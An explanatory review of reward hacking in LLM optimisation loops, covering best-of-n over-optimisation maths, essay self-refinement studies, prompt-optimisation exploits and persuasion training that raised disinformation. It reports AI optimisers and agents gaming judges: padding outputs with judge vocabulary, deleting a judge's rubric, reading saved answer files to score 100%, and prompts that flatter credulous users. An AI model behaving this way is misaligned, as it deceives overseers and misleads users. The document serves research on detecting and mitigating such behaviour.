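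Many papers, including the one by Gao and colleagues, treat the formula as exact. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* that it is only an upper bound. In their example, a system has two equally likely outputs, one good and one bad. Selection can at most return the good one every time, so the divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, however large n becomes. The formula gives 1.84 nats for n = 16 and keeps growing with n. The formula is accurate when the n drafts are very unlikely to include duplicates, as with longer texts.

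### The curves from 2022

The standard account of over-optimisation comes from Gao and colleagues. Human ratings were too expensive to collect throughout optimisation, so they used a reward model, a network trained to predict which of two responses people prefer. The scores from this 6-billion-parameter "gold" model served as the measure of true quality. They used its labels to train smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised responses from GPT-3-type models against each proxy and tracked both the proxy and gold scores.

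The proxy score kept climbing while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, they fitted the gain in the gold score with two formulas:

- best-of-n: d × (α − β × d)
- reinforcement learning: d × (α − β × log d)

The constant α reflects how fast the target improves at first, and β how fast the proxy's errors reduce that gain. In the best-of-n formula, the gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls to zero at twice that distance, which is four times the KL. The formula was chosen on data up to n = 1,000 and still predicted the results well when tested up to n = 60,000.

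Normally distributed random error would explain α, but not the fall. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to responses unlike anything in the proxy's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy learns to reward length, and selection then picks answers far longer than anyone wants.

Over-optimisation was less severe with larger proxies and with proxies trained on more comparisons. A larger response-writing model started from a higher level but did not over-optimise more. Reinforcement learning needed much more KL than best-of-n to reach the same peak, so Gao and colleagues warn against using KL to compare methods. Some changes to a model increase KL without affecting either score, and a very small, targeted change can greatly alter behaviour. The two methods looked much more alike when their results were plotted against the proxy score.

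These are old models, and their target was itself a model's opinion. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and asked how the best achievable gain depends on the proxy's training data. In their theory it grows roughly as

√(min(log M, K))

where M is the number of comparisons behind the proxy and K is the permitted KL. Whichever is smaller sets the limit. In the experiments they increased M from 600 to 300,000, and the peak gain closely followed √log M. That quantity only goes from 2.5 to 3.6 over the whole range. More data does let a loop push harder before quality drops, but a scorer trained on 500 times as many judgements is nowhere near 500 times as safe to optimise. (For the smallest proxy, log M fitted almost as well as its square root, so the exact form is less certain than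 the slow growth.)

### Other shapes, and choosing n

The rise and fall is one possibility among several. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, list four shapes that the target can trace as n grows: steady improvement, a rise followed by a fall, a fall followed by a rise, and decline from the start. Which one occurs depends on how the target varies with the proxy percentile u. If T(u) is the average target value at percentile u, the average target value under best-of-n is

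∫ T(u) · n·u^(n−1) du, taken from 0 to 1

As n grows, this average depends more and more on the top of the ranking. At n = 64, about half the weight falls on the top 1% of texts, so a scorer could be very accurate on the other 99% and still select a bad text.

Khalaf and colleagues' method, HedgeTune, uses the formula to find the best n. It takes a sample of responses with both proxy scores and trusted target scores, converts the proxy scores to percentiles, and solves for the n at which the target stops improving. The trusted scores can come from a better but more expensive scorer. HedgeTune needs them only once, but it can't work without them because the proxy scores don't show where the target peaks.

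The same method can tune *soft best-of-n*, which picks a draft at random but favours higher-scoring ones, so that one inflated score doesn't decide the outcome. In a test where the proxy misjudged only the top 5% of responses, tuned soft selection gave a true reward about 10% higher than plain best-of-n once n reached about 50. When a proxy always conflicted with the target, the best setting was no selection.

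Tuning n is worthwhile. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) proves that best-of-n with the right n is optimal by one common standard, how often its texts win head-to-head comparisons. However, it is still vulnerable to reward hacking.

The target curve can turn more than once, although Khalaf and colleagues present a theorem that it turns at most once. Suppose we rank drafts by proxy score, and the bottom 50% are useless, the next 45% good, the next 4.95% useless and the top 0.05% good. The chance that the highest-scoring of n drafts is good is 45% with n = 1, 75% with n = 4, 5% with n = 100 and 92% with n = 5,000, so the curve turns twice. Gui and colleagues correctly state that the best-of-n curve has no more turns than the graph of T(u). HedgeTune's search for a single peak is therefore safe if that graph has a single peak, and people can check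 this on the same sample of trusted scores.

Gui and colleagues tested how often real scorers fail in this way, using 13 trained reward models and five kinds of task with known answers, with 32 responses per question. In 6 of the 65 combinations of model and task, all involving writing code, responses in the top eighth of scores were less often correct than average. With one reward model, accuracy peaked at n = 2 and had fallen 5.9 percentage points by n = 32. With three others, it fell as soon as there was a second draft to choose from. The other 59 combinations showed no such failure, but one could still appear beyond n = 32, because a defect confined to the best-scoring thousandth of texts would barely show until n was in the hundreds.

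An average over many tasks can also hide a failure. Across all 60 tasks in the robot experiment, Khattar and colleagues found that going from 1 candidate to 75 raised the rate of safe completion from 43.8% to 47.0%, even with the faulty simulators. On one task, handing over a soda, completion fell from 50% with 5 candidates to 10% with 75. They made only ten attempts at each setting and picked out this task because it showed the effect, but the same could happen with leaflets for one class of medicine.

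### What a limit on KL guarantees

If moving far from the original outputs is risky, a limit on KL should offer some protection. Wahi works out how much. Put P and T on the same scale and define the gap g(π) = P(π) − T(π), the amount by which the scorer overrates the system. Suppose the error on any single text lies in a range of width M. Then

|g(π′) − g(π)| ≤ M × √(KL / 2)

When the output distribution changes, the average of a quantity with range M can shift by at most M times the share of probability that has moved. By Pinsker's inequality, that share is at most √(KL/2). A constant error has M = 0, so the gap can't change, which agrees with the earlier conclusion that such errors are harmless.

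The bound is useful for small changes. With M = 0.5 and a divergence of 0.02 nats, the gap can grow by at most 0.05. For best-of-16, the bound is already √(1.84/2) × M ≈ 0.96M, and the gap could never change by more than M anyway. From n = 20, the bound exceeds M and rules out nothing. It also limits only the disagreement between the two functions, so the text can get worse while a loop stays well within it.

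A method that moves less far from the original output probabilities can still be more open to exploitation. Wahi proves this with an example of three equally likely outputs. All three have a true reward of 0, but the scorer wrongly gives the second a 1. The first method can either keep the original probabilities or move to (0.70, 0.15, 0.15). The second method can keep them or move to (0.33, 0.40, 0.27). The first can move about 20 times as far (0.280 nats against 0.013), but only away from the overrated output, so the largest gap between its average score and average true reward is the initial 0.33. The second can move towards that output, which raises its gap to 0.40.

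### Five outputs and two faulty scorers

A slightly larger example from Wahi shows how the place of the scorer's error decides what happens. A system can produce five outputs:

| Output | Starting probability | True reward | Scorer A | Scorer B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.500 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.90 |
| b | 0.300 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 0.160 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| d | 0.035 | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
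| e | 0.005 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Scorer A's scores are close to the true reward for the common outputs but far too high for the two rare ones. Scorer B makes a large error only on the most common output, which is worthless but gets 0.90. Without optimisation, the average true reward is 0.31.

Under Scorer A, the probability that best-of-n returns a given output is F^n − G^n, where F is the total starting probability of that output and all lower-scoring ones, and G is the total for the lower-scoring ones alone. For output c these are 0.96 and 0.80. With n = 8 the chance of returning c is 0.96^8 − 0.80^8, or 55%, up from 16%. Doing this for all five outputs gives:

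| n | Average score from Scorer A | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| 8 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| 16 | 0.85 | 0.63 |
| 64 | 0.93 | 0.35 |
| 256 | 0.98 | 0.18 |
| 1,024 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Up to n = 8, more drafts mainly raise the chance of finding c. After that, d and then e appear often enough to be selected, and the true reward falls towards 0.10, the value of e. The score column does not show this turning point. Over-optimisation begins after n = 8, but at n = 64 the true reward is still above its starting value, although it has fallen by almost half from its peak. It is below the starting value only from n = 87, which is where the *Correlated Proxies* definition would first apply.

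The KL bound is too loose here to be much use as a warning. Scorer A's errors range from −0.10 to 0.90, so M is 1, and at n = 16 the bound allows the gap to change by up to 0.96. The actual change is 0.24.

With scorer B, adding a second draft lowers the true reward from 0.31 to 0.18, because the overrated output is already the most common. With n = 4, the true reward falls to 0.05, while the average score has risen from 0.75 to 0.89.

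Wahi runs two other methods on the same five outputs. The first stands in for weight training and can shift probability freely among them. The second, a stand-in for a prompt of limited length, can only tilt the probabilities in one fixed direction by a limited amount.

| Method | Scorer A: highest true reward | Scorer A: final true reward | Scorer B: final true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n, up to n = 4,096 | 0.68 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
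| Free shifting (for training) | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.09 |
| Limited tilting (for prompting) | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.04 |

The final values depend on where each run stops, so they don't rank the methods. The limited method does best under Scorer A because it can't shift entirely to the rare output e. The same limit doesn't protect against Scorer B's flaw, which involves something the system already does half the time. Real prompts and training don't follow these formulas, and five outputs can't show how often either flaw occurs in practice.

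### Is prompt search safer because the weights stay fixed?

There are some good reasons to prefer prompt search to training. People can read a prompt and restore the old version, and a prompt may be unable to produce some of the behaviour that training can. Wahi proves in one line that if training could reach every output distribution that prompts can, its worst possible gap would be at least as large as that of prompt search. Wahi also cites some supporting evidence from a 2026 comparison by Liu and colleagues, in which reinforcement learning was better at finding loopholes than methods that left the weights unchanged. The difference was 25-fold in an example about social-media engagement, but Wahi cautions against applying that figure to other settings.

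But keeping the weights fixed does not by itself prevent the text from getting worse as the score rises. Best-of-n never changes the weights, yet text quality rose and then fell in both the 2022 experiments and the five-output example. Changing the weights makes a worse outcome possible, but training will not necessarily reach it. A system's output depends on more than its weights, and the scorer makes the same errors whichever part of the system the loop changes.

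A prompt can do more harm than selection in one respect. Suppose 1% of drafts leave out all the warnings, and the scorer rates those highest. Best-of-16 returns such a draft at most 15% of the time (1 − 0.99^16), because it can only choose from what the model writes. Adding the line "Include only what helps the patient feel confident about the medicine" to the prompt could raise the share from 1% to 99% without any selection. The output distribution would then diverge from the original by at least 4.5 nats, more than best-of-240 can produce.

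Combining prompt search with best-of-16 sampling also makes the problem worse. If a prompt makes only 20% of drafts score well without being better, up from a smaller share, best-of-16 returns one of them 97% of the time. The limit of 1.84 nats still holds, but it applies to the distance from the new prompt's outputs, not the original prompt's.

For the same reason, limiting the size of prompt edits does not limit how much behaviour changes. If a team lets the optimiser add at most 20 words per round, the line about confidence would fit and could alter every leaflet, while 300 words of formatting examples might alter almost nothing. GEPA's reversed search, with its trivia about honey and dolphins, showed that harmless-looking text can change behaviour a lot. Edits also accumulate across rounds, and fifty small ones can amount to a new prompt.

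Edit limits are still useful because short changes are easier for people to review and leave less room for copying test answers into the prompt. To limit changes in behaviour, a team has to run the old and new prompts on the same separate set of inputs and compare the outputs. Many commercial models don't provide the probability of each text under both prompts, which is needed to compute the KL divergence exactly, but a team can count how many leaflets lose a warning under each prompt using only the leaflets and their sources.

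## Reward hacking in refinement loops and optimised prompts

Refinement loops and prompt optimisation can raise a judge's scores further than best-of-n can, because an LLM revises the text or prompt in response to the judge's verdicts. Researchers have found that both methods can raise these scores without a matching improvement in the work.

### College essays edited five times

In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) started with 23 personal essays that people had written for college applications. One copy of an LLM, the judge, scored each essay from 1 to 10 on conventions (grammar and punctuation), depth, details and style, gave an overall score, and suggested improvements. A second copy, the author, rewrote the essay using this feedback. Each essay went through five rounds.

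The new version always replaced the old one, even if it scored lower. Unlike best-of-n, this loop involved no selection between candidates, so any pressure towards a higher score came through the feedback.

Pan and colleagues used human ratings as the standard of true quality. They hired 23 people with a background in the humanities to score the essays on the same rubric. Three people rated each version, and nobody saw two versions from the same editing run.

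Two LLM judges also scored the essays. The *online judge* worked inside the loop and had access to earlier versions and its own earlier feedback. The *offline judge* was the same model with the same instructions, but it received one essay at a time, and the author never received its scores.

With GPT-3.5 in both roles, the online judge and the human raters gave the original essays similar scores, but the online judge scored the edited versions much higher than the humans did. In the last round, the human ratings fell while the online judge's scores stayed level. The offline judge, which was the same model scoring the same essays without the conversation, stayed close to the human ratings throughout, so the inflation depended on something in the conversation.

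Pan and colleagues also varied how many earlier rounds each role could see:

| | Author sees 1 round | Author sees 3 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Judge sees 1 round | Online judge overrates the essays | No significant gap |
| Judge sees 3 rounds | No significant gap | Online judge overrates them more |

Neither of two possible explanations fits all the results. Their own explanation is that the author and judge, being the same model, misread the rubric in the same way, and that a shared conversation leads both towards text they misjudge. But the offline judge is also the same model, so it should have misjudged those essays too. The other explanation is that a judge becomes more generous when it sees that the author has followed its advice. But then it should also have overrated the essays when it saw three rounds and the author saw one. Each cell of the table is based on 23 essays, so "no significant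 gap" could also mean a small gap that the experiment couldn't detect.

Conventions was the only part of the rubric on which human ratings kept rising with the online judge's scores. On depth, details and style, human ratings either stopped improving after the first round or fell. Grammar has fairly clear right answers, which probably makes the judge's scores less likely to drift from human ratings.

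GPT-4 showed a weaker effect. Its online judge overrated the middle versions, but the human ratings rose again in the later rounds and the gap between the two sets of scores narrowed. Pan and colleagues suggest that stronger models may be less prone to reward hacking. However, two models are too few to establish a trend, and both are now very old.

### Evidence from newer models

There seems to be no direct replication on current models with human ratings at every round. Several newer studies test parts of the question.

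*Writing as a testbed for open ended agents* (2025) reports human ratings of texts that three models edited over ten steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made correct edits most often, but it added so much new material that the meaning drifted and the ratings of its texts fell. GPT-4o made correct edits less often but was more cautious, and its texts improved steadily. This supports the finding that readers can come to like a text less as editing continues, and suggests that one likely cause is how much the model adds.

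In *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (2026), LLMs wrote data science projects, received grades and feedback from other LLMs, and revised their work. The average score rose from 59% to 76%, and 13 of those 17 points came after the first round of feedback. GPT-6 Sol gained only 4 points from a starting score of 89%, while Haiku 4.5 went from 7% to 53%. Some rules set a project's whole score to zero, so fixing one fault could raise a score a lot. Many of these gains are probably real, but higher LLM grades aren't enough to prove it.

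*How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* (2026) is closer to a test of hacking, because it changed the rhetoric of research papers but not their underlying science. After one rewrite by Claude Opus 4.8, AI reviewers' overall ratings rose by an average of 0.289 points under the study's standard protocol. The gain reached 0.410 after a second rewrite, and a third added little. GPT-5.5's rewrites raised ratings by only 0.080 after three rounds. Some reviewers' ratings kept rising while others levelled off or partly fell, so much of the gain depended on which model wrote and which one reviewed. Clearer writing may deserve a slightly better review, but the gain should not depend so much on the reviewer.

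These results suggest that the first round or two of feedback brings most of the benefit, and that later rounds need a check from outside the loop. A simple precaution is to start a new conversation each time the judge scores a text. With GPT-3.5, this would probably have removed most of the score inflation. However, Pan and colleagues' offline judge never guided the edits, so their experiment doesn't show how reliable its scores would have been if it had.

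An experiment in weight training gives some reason for doubt. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026), a model with 4 billion parameters learned from its own verdicts on its answers to grade-school maths problems, with no answer key. The share of answers that the judge passed rose from 71.6% to 93.8%, while the share that were correct stayed near 20%. Before training, the judge already passed about 65% of the wrong answers. If it passed every correct one, that figure had reached about 92% by the end:

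(0.938 − 0.202) / (1 − 0.202) ≈ 0.92

When the reward came from an answer key instead, accuracy rose by about 3 points and the judge's pass rate hardly changed. The inflation therefore came from training against the judge. It was weaker for Llama-3.1-8B, whose judge passed only 13% of wrong answers at the start.

### PrefPO: comparing outputs instead of scoring them

If an LLM's scores are unreliable, an optimiser could ask it to compare outputs instead. *PrefPO* (Singhal, Tambwekar and Maamari, 2026) does this, on the grounds that judging which of two outputs is better is easier than scoring each accurately.

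PrefPO starts with a prompt and a plain-language list of criteria. It keeps a pool of prompts and draws two at random in each round. An LLM produces outputs from both prompts. A second LLM, the *discriminator*, reads the outputs and the criteria, picks the better set and writes feedback. It never sees the prompts, so it judges them only by their outputs. An optimiser LLM then rewrites the losing prompt using the feedback, and the new version joins the pool.

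The discriminator's preference is still an imperfect proxy. On nine reasoning tasks, PrefPO's prompts averaged 87.5% accuracy when the discriminator had the correct answers and 83.9% when it didn't. Choosing the final prompt from the pool also still requires a numerical score. In the instruction-following test described below, Singhal and colleagues ran each prompt 20 times and chose the first one that passed every time or, if none did, the one with the highest pass rate.

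That test used 148 writing requests that GPT-4o had failed at least once in 20 attempts, each with rules that a program can check, such as "fewer than 300 words". The optimiser reworded each request to make GPT-4o follow the rules more reliably. Singhal and colleagues call it *prompt hacking* when a rewording adds restrictions that the criteria don't require, to make passing easier. For example, one request was for a dog cage advertisement of under 200 words, with the word "unfortunately" three to five times. An optimised prompt set a limit of 150 words and required the word exactly three times.

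This is a looser notion than reward hacking. A 150-word advertisement meets a 200-word limit, and a safety margin is sensible when a model counts words badly. The restriction does harm when it makes the text worse in a way that the program doesn't check. If a medicine leaflet had to be under 300 words and the optimised prompt asked for fewer than 200, every leaflet would pass, but some might omit a warning to fit. Singhal and colleagues argue that such restrictions lower the quality of responses, but their flag rates count restrictions in prompts and don't measure response quality.

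They compared PrefPO with TextGrad, an optimiser that repeatedly revises a single prompt using written criticism, and with PrefPO-Minimal, a version that tells the optimiser to change as little as possible. Another LLM, GPT-4.1, looked for prompt hacking:

| Prompts | Share flagged as hacking | Average length compared with the original | Requests passed in all 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 12.8% | 1.0 | None, by selection |
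| PrefPO-Minimal | 31% | 2.2 times | 75.7% |
| PrefPO | 37% | 4.7 times | 82.4% |
| TextGrad | 86% | 14.7 times | 84.5% |

The first row tests the detector on the original prompts, which no optimiser had changed. GPT-4.1 still flagged 19 of the 148. One of them asked for startup ideas for developing regions and added that the response should be in English. GPT-4.1 treated the language instruction as a possible hack because none of the criteria mentioned language.

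Suppose the detector catches every real hack and wrongly flags 12.8% of clean prompts. The true share of hacked prompts is then

(flag rate − 0.128) / (1 − 0.128)

which is 84% for TextGrad and 28% for PrefPO. On this assumption, the false flags make little difference to TextGrad's figure and the contrast between the two methods becomes sharper.

But the detector is told to examine every line, so a longer prompt also gives it more to flag. If false flags were proportional to length, it would flag a clean prompt 14.7 times as long as the original with probability 1 − 0.872^14.7, or 87%, and one 4.7 times as long with probability 47%. Both figures are slightly above the rates that Singhal and colleagues found. This is an extreme assumption, and their examples include plainly real restrictions, such as changing "at least 50" sentences to "exactly 65". Still, the flag rates alone can't separate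 the effect of hacking from that of length. The detector's three votes on each prompt were usually unanimous, but all three could be wrong in the same way. People would need to check a sample of its verdicts, and Singhal and colleagues call for larger human studies.

The results also don't show that comparisons cause less hacking than scores. Like PrefPO, TextGrad relies on written criticism, and the two methods differ in several other ways. Singhal and colleagues suggest that revising only the losing prompt may help by stopping changes from piling up. Runs with and without the instruction to make minimal changes give a cleaner comparison, since nothing else differed. With the instruction, the number of flagged prompts fell by about nine, and the share of requests that passed every run fell by almost 7 percentage points.

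### Copying a judge's vocabulary

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes months of running prompt-optimisation loops for contract analysis, legal compliance and code review. A judge's pass rate rose from 23.1% to 80.0% in a working system.

In the compliance tasks, an LLM agent read a contract clause, decided whether it broke a policy, quoted the offending words and explained the problem. A human reviewer had already done the same. An LLM judge then compared the agent's explanation with the reviewer's. The judge gave a lot of weight to particular terms and sometimes failed sound explanations that didn't use them. The optimiser rewrote the agent's prompt so that every explanation opened with a fixed preamble full of those terms. The pass rate jumped, but precision did not improve.

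Wahi attributes the whole gain to wording. The evidence is good but incomplete, because precision measures whether the agent finds the right defects, not whether it explains them well. Some explanations that originally failed may have been sound, and received credit only once the wording changed. GEPA's instructions about answer formats raised scores similarly. But if the preamble alone is enough to pass, the score no longer separates good explanations from empty ones.

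The compliance test sets were also small, with at most 19 cases each. At that size, 23.1% can only be 3 out of 13, and 80.0% must be 4 out of 5, 8 out of 10 or 12 out of 15. The two rates therefore probably cover different sets of cases, and the size of the jump is less certain than the fact that it happened.

Other failures in the same paper involved different parts of the scorer. In one, the loop was improving the instructions for a judge that rated code from 1 to 5. The optimiser replaced the whole rubric with a placeholder, so the judge wrote prose with no ratings, and the scoring program filled in a 3 for everything. Because a constant 3 was closer to the human ratings than the judge's real scores, the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the loop selected the placeholder.

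The paper's clearest example of over-optimisation began with a software bug that mislabelled some faulty contracts as compliant. The agent correctly reported that one of them lacked mandatory tax clauses, but the scorer counted this as a mistake. The optimiser then deleted the tax rules from the agent's prompt.

Agents with access to files also found saved copies of the expected answers. They scored 100% on 47 contract cases, compared with 68.1% when Wahi removed the files and the tools for reading them.

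Better instructions for the judge did not help much. Wahi rewrote the code judge's rubric four times, and its exact agreement with the reference ratings never rose above the original 46.3%. Making the judge write its reasons before its scores, with no change to the rubric, raised agreement to 51.9%. (A model had supplied the reference ratings for 39 of the 54 code collections, so this is mostly agreement with another model.)

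Optimised prompts often bring real improvement. On Wahi's largest test set, one run raised the pass rate by 11.1 points on the 81 cases used for optimisation and by 10.5 points on 19 held-out cases. *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026) found that three independent runs brought gains on topics not used for optimisation.

Testing on fresh cases doesn't correct a faulty judge, so *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* also compared its judges with a human on 48 held-out pairs. Agreement on factual support was 0.60, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. That makes the gains more believable, but the judges may still make errors that an optimiser could exploit.

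### Reading the exploit in the prompt

Wahi could see what the optimiser had done because the preamble was there in the prompt. Biddulph and Carroll tested how far this advantage goes in *Prompt optimization makes misalignment legible*. They ran GEPA, the optimiser that revises prompts by diagnosing failures, in three settings with deliberately faulty scorers:

- **Hinted questions.** Half of a set of multiple-choice questions came with a hint pointing to a wrong answer. The scorer rewarded the model for following the hint, or for answering correctly if there was none.
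- **Targeted flattery.** Simulated users brought mistaken or speculative ideas, along with notes on their past behaviour. The scorer rewarded agreement only with users who had trusted AI advice uncritically.
- **Word chains.** The model linked words through familiar phrases, as in rock, roll, dice, and then criticised its own chain. An LLM grader read the criticism, so admitting a flaw could cost points.

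Most of the prompts that caused frequent hacking described the exploit in plain words. In the flattery setting, one prompt instructed the model to check the user's history, then debunk an idea if the user was a sceptic and validate it if they were a believer. Its sample replies to someone who thought their tiles were tracking them included one for sceptics, which said there was no scientific evidence for this, and one for believers, which called industrial surveillance a documented reality.

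Biddulph and Carroll also used reinforcement learning to train models in the same settings. At similar rates of hacking, the trained models mentioned the exploit less consistently in their written reasoning. The comparison somewhat favours prompts, because Biddulph and Carroll chose settings where a model can hack without reasoning about it in writing. Exploits in programming tasks usually take planning, so a trained model's reasoning is more likely to reveal them.

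If an optimised prompt describes an exploit in readable text, people can delete that description. Biddulph and Carroll use an LLM to remove the instructions that describe the exploit and keep the rest, a method they call *prompt sanitisation*. After sanitisation, hacking generally became less frequent and the true reward rose, while the proxy score fell.

The proxy score falls because the deleted lines had been raising it, so a team can't use the same score to decide whether sanitisation worked. If the loop resumed with the same scorer, the exploit would probably return. A more lasting repair is to use the prompt to find the fault in the scorer, then fix that fault. In the word game, for example, Biddulph and Carroll suggest removing the model's commentary before the answer goes to the grader.

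Sanitisation sometimes left *remnants*, lines that looked harmless but still caused some hacking. In the multiple-choice setting, some hints were fake scripts that appeared to grade the answer. A remnant that described the model as "a logic engine designed to interact with a grading script" made it copy the script's answer more often. In the flattery setting, an instruction to use jargon such as "Quantum" and "RFID" tended to make the model support users' beliefs with pseudoscience. Even with these remnants, hacking was less common than before sanitisation.

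An optimised prompt also may not mention an exploit that the model was already using. In an early version of the word game, the instructions asked for a ruthlessly critical assessment, but the model often wrote no criticism even before optimisation, so GEPA did not need to add an instruction to leave it out. Biddulph and Carroll had to require a list of possible objections before they could study how the exploit developed.

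In two of the three settings, no optimised prompt earned as much reward as a model trained with reinforcement learning. Some strategies may be hard to put into words, or GEPA may have searched less effectively. Showing GEPA examples of a trained model's behaviour closed part of the gap. A prompt that earns less reward than a trained model may not describe everything the model has learned, so reading the prompt is an imperfect way to inspect the model.

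Biddulph and Carroll also knew what to look for, since they had built the faults. An instruction to validate believers is obviously wrong, but Wahi's preamble could pass for a house style and a 150-word limit for ordinary caution. To recognise either as an exploit, a reviewer would need to know what the judge overvalues or how the extra restriction harms the output, and would probably have to compare outputs with and without the suspect line.

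## How raising one score can lower accuracy

A text can also become less true as its score rises. There is a short argument for how this could happen, and recent experiments on selling, persuasion and instruction following test most of its steps.

### The argument

1. The scorer does not check whether a text is true.
2. Some false or misleading texts score higher than the best true ones.
3. The search can reach those texts.
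4. Therefore, a strong enough search will choose one of them.

For best-of-n, "strong enough" has an exact meaning. Suppose each draft has a probability q of being a false text that outscores every true one. The winner is false if any of the n drafts is like this, which happens with probability

1 − (1 − q)^n

If q is 0.5%, this comes to 8% for n = 16, 39% for n = 100 and 99% for n = 1,000. So the argument covers where a search ends up, but not how soon it gets there. A loop that compares 16 drafts may rarely run into the problem.

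If a scorer ignores truth, the top-scoring text is likely, but not certain, to be false. Limiting the choice to true texts lowers the highest available score unless a true text already has it. A scorer that checks truth but makes mistakes can also give a false text the top score.

Accuracy can fall long before a search reaches the highest-scoring text. This can happen if false claims are more common in high-scoring texts than in low-scoring ones. Most of the experiments test this weaker condition, because they use moderate amounts of selection or training.

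### Training on an audience's choices

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained the weights of two open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over an audience. The models wrote sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. For each source, the model wrote two versions and 20 simulated readers chose between them. Each reader was GPT-4o mini playing a character, such as Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. One training method made the model more likely to produce the version that most readers preferred. The other also taught the model to predict the readers' comments on both versions.

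The readers saw the two versions but not the source, so they could not tell whether a plausible claim went beyond it. GPT-4o then checked the campaign statements and posts for "disinformation", meaning numbers or other quantitative claims absent from the source. It checked the sales pitches for misrepresentation, based on the US law against unfair and deceptive business practices.

These are the results of the second training method on 1,024 new sources per task:

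| Model and task | Win rate against the untrained model | Texts flagged before training | Texts flagged after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, sales | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Llama, sales | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Qwen, elections | 53.0% | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Llama, elections | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Qwen, social media | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Llama, social media | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |

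The largest rise in disinformation that El and Zou report is 188.6%, for Qwen's social media posts. This is a relative change, from 1.66% of posts to 4.79%, or from about 17 posts in 1,024 to about 49. The rise is too large to be chance, but over 95% of the trained model's posts still had no flagged number. On the same task, Llama's disinformation rate fell by 28.9%, even though its posts also became more popular with the readers. Llama's rate was much higher than Qwen's before training and still slightly higher afterward.

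The evidence on sales is weaker. Llama's 14.0% rise in misrepresentation amounts to about three more pitches in 1,024, which could easily be chance. Some of the headline comparisons in *Moloch's Bargain* also combine different training runs. The 6.3% gain in sales comes from the first training method and the 14.0% rise in misrepresentation from the second. The 4.9% gain in votes comes from Llama, but the 22.3% rise in disinformation paired with it comes from Qwen. Each of these runs showed both a gain and a rise, but its figures differed from the headline pair.

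The disinformation check is also narrow. It caught a post that gave the death toll of a bombing as 80 when the figure in the article was at least 78, but it would miss an invented motive or quotation that contained no number. It would also flag a correct figure that the model added from its own knowledge. El and Zou compared GPT-4o's verdicts with human ones on 20 examples for each check, and they matched on 18 of the 20 for misrepresentation and for each of the two kinds of disinformation. But 20 examples are too few to rule out false alarms on 1% of texts, which would be a large share of the flags when only 2% to 7% of texts are flagged.

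People also preferred the trained model's sales pitches. El and Zou showed 38 participants pairs of product descriptions, one written by Llama before training and one after, and asked which would make them more likely to buy. They chose the trained model's text in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%, close to the simulated readers' 55.9%. This doesn't show that people preferred the misleading pitches. At a flag rate of 2.6%, about one of the 49 pitches in the test would have been misleading, so most of the preference must have had another cause, such as livelier writing.

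The harm also depended on the audience. El and Zou repeated the training with readers defined only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. The average gains were larger in every task, but disinformation in campaign statements did not change on average. In Qwen's social media posts, disinformation rose by 77.4% with one training method and fell by 11.9% with the other.

Raising a score that doesn't measure truth can therefore lower accuracy, but Llama's social media posts show that it doesn't always. Real audiences might also be harder to mislead than simulated ones because, as El and Zou note, they can draw on outside knowledge and penalise invented claims.

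### Do false claims persuade better than true ones?

The argument depends most on its second step, that false texts can outscore the best true ones. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), the largest relevant study, tested 19 LLMs on 76,977 UK adults. Each LLM tried to move a participant towards a given position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100, and the persuasive effect was the difference in ratings from a control group that had no such conversation.

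Hackenburg and colleagues used GPT-4o to extract 466,769 checkable claims from the conversations. A version of GPT-4o with web search then rated each claim from 0 (completely inaccurate) to 100 (completely accurate). Two professional fact-checkers rated 198 of the messages, and their ratings correlated with the model's at 0.84. All 198 came from one LLM, so the agreement is weaker evidence that the method worked on the others. The model's average rating was 77, and 81% of claims scored above 50, the study's threshold for accuracy.

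Hackenburg and colleagues then compared ways of making the LLMs more persuasive. One was best-of-n selection. They trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would change someone's opinion, and used it to pick the most persuasive of at least 12 replies at every turn. Another was supervised training, which changed the model's weights so that it imitated about 9,000 especially persuasive conversations. Hackenburg and colleagues found these effects, in percentage points:

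| Change | Effect on persuasion | Effect on the share of accurate claims |
|---|---|---|
| Selecting the most persuasive reply (two Llama models) | +2.32 | −2.22 |
| Supervised training (the same two models) | +0.26, not significant | +4.89 |
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of August 2024 | +3.50 | −12.53 |
| Telling Llama-3.1-405B to use made-up information | −0.73, not significant | −2.51 |

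The first row is the closest to a score-driven loop. Selecting for persuasion alone made the text more persuasive but slightly less accurate. The difference between the two versions of GPT-4o is much larger, but only OpenAI knows what changed in training, so it may have nothing to do with optimising for persuasion.

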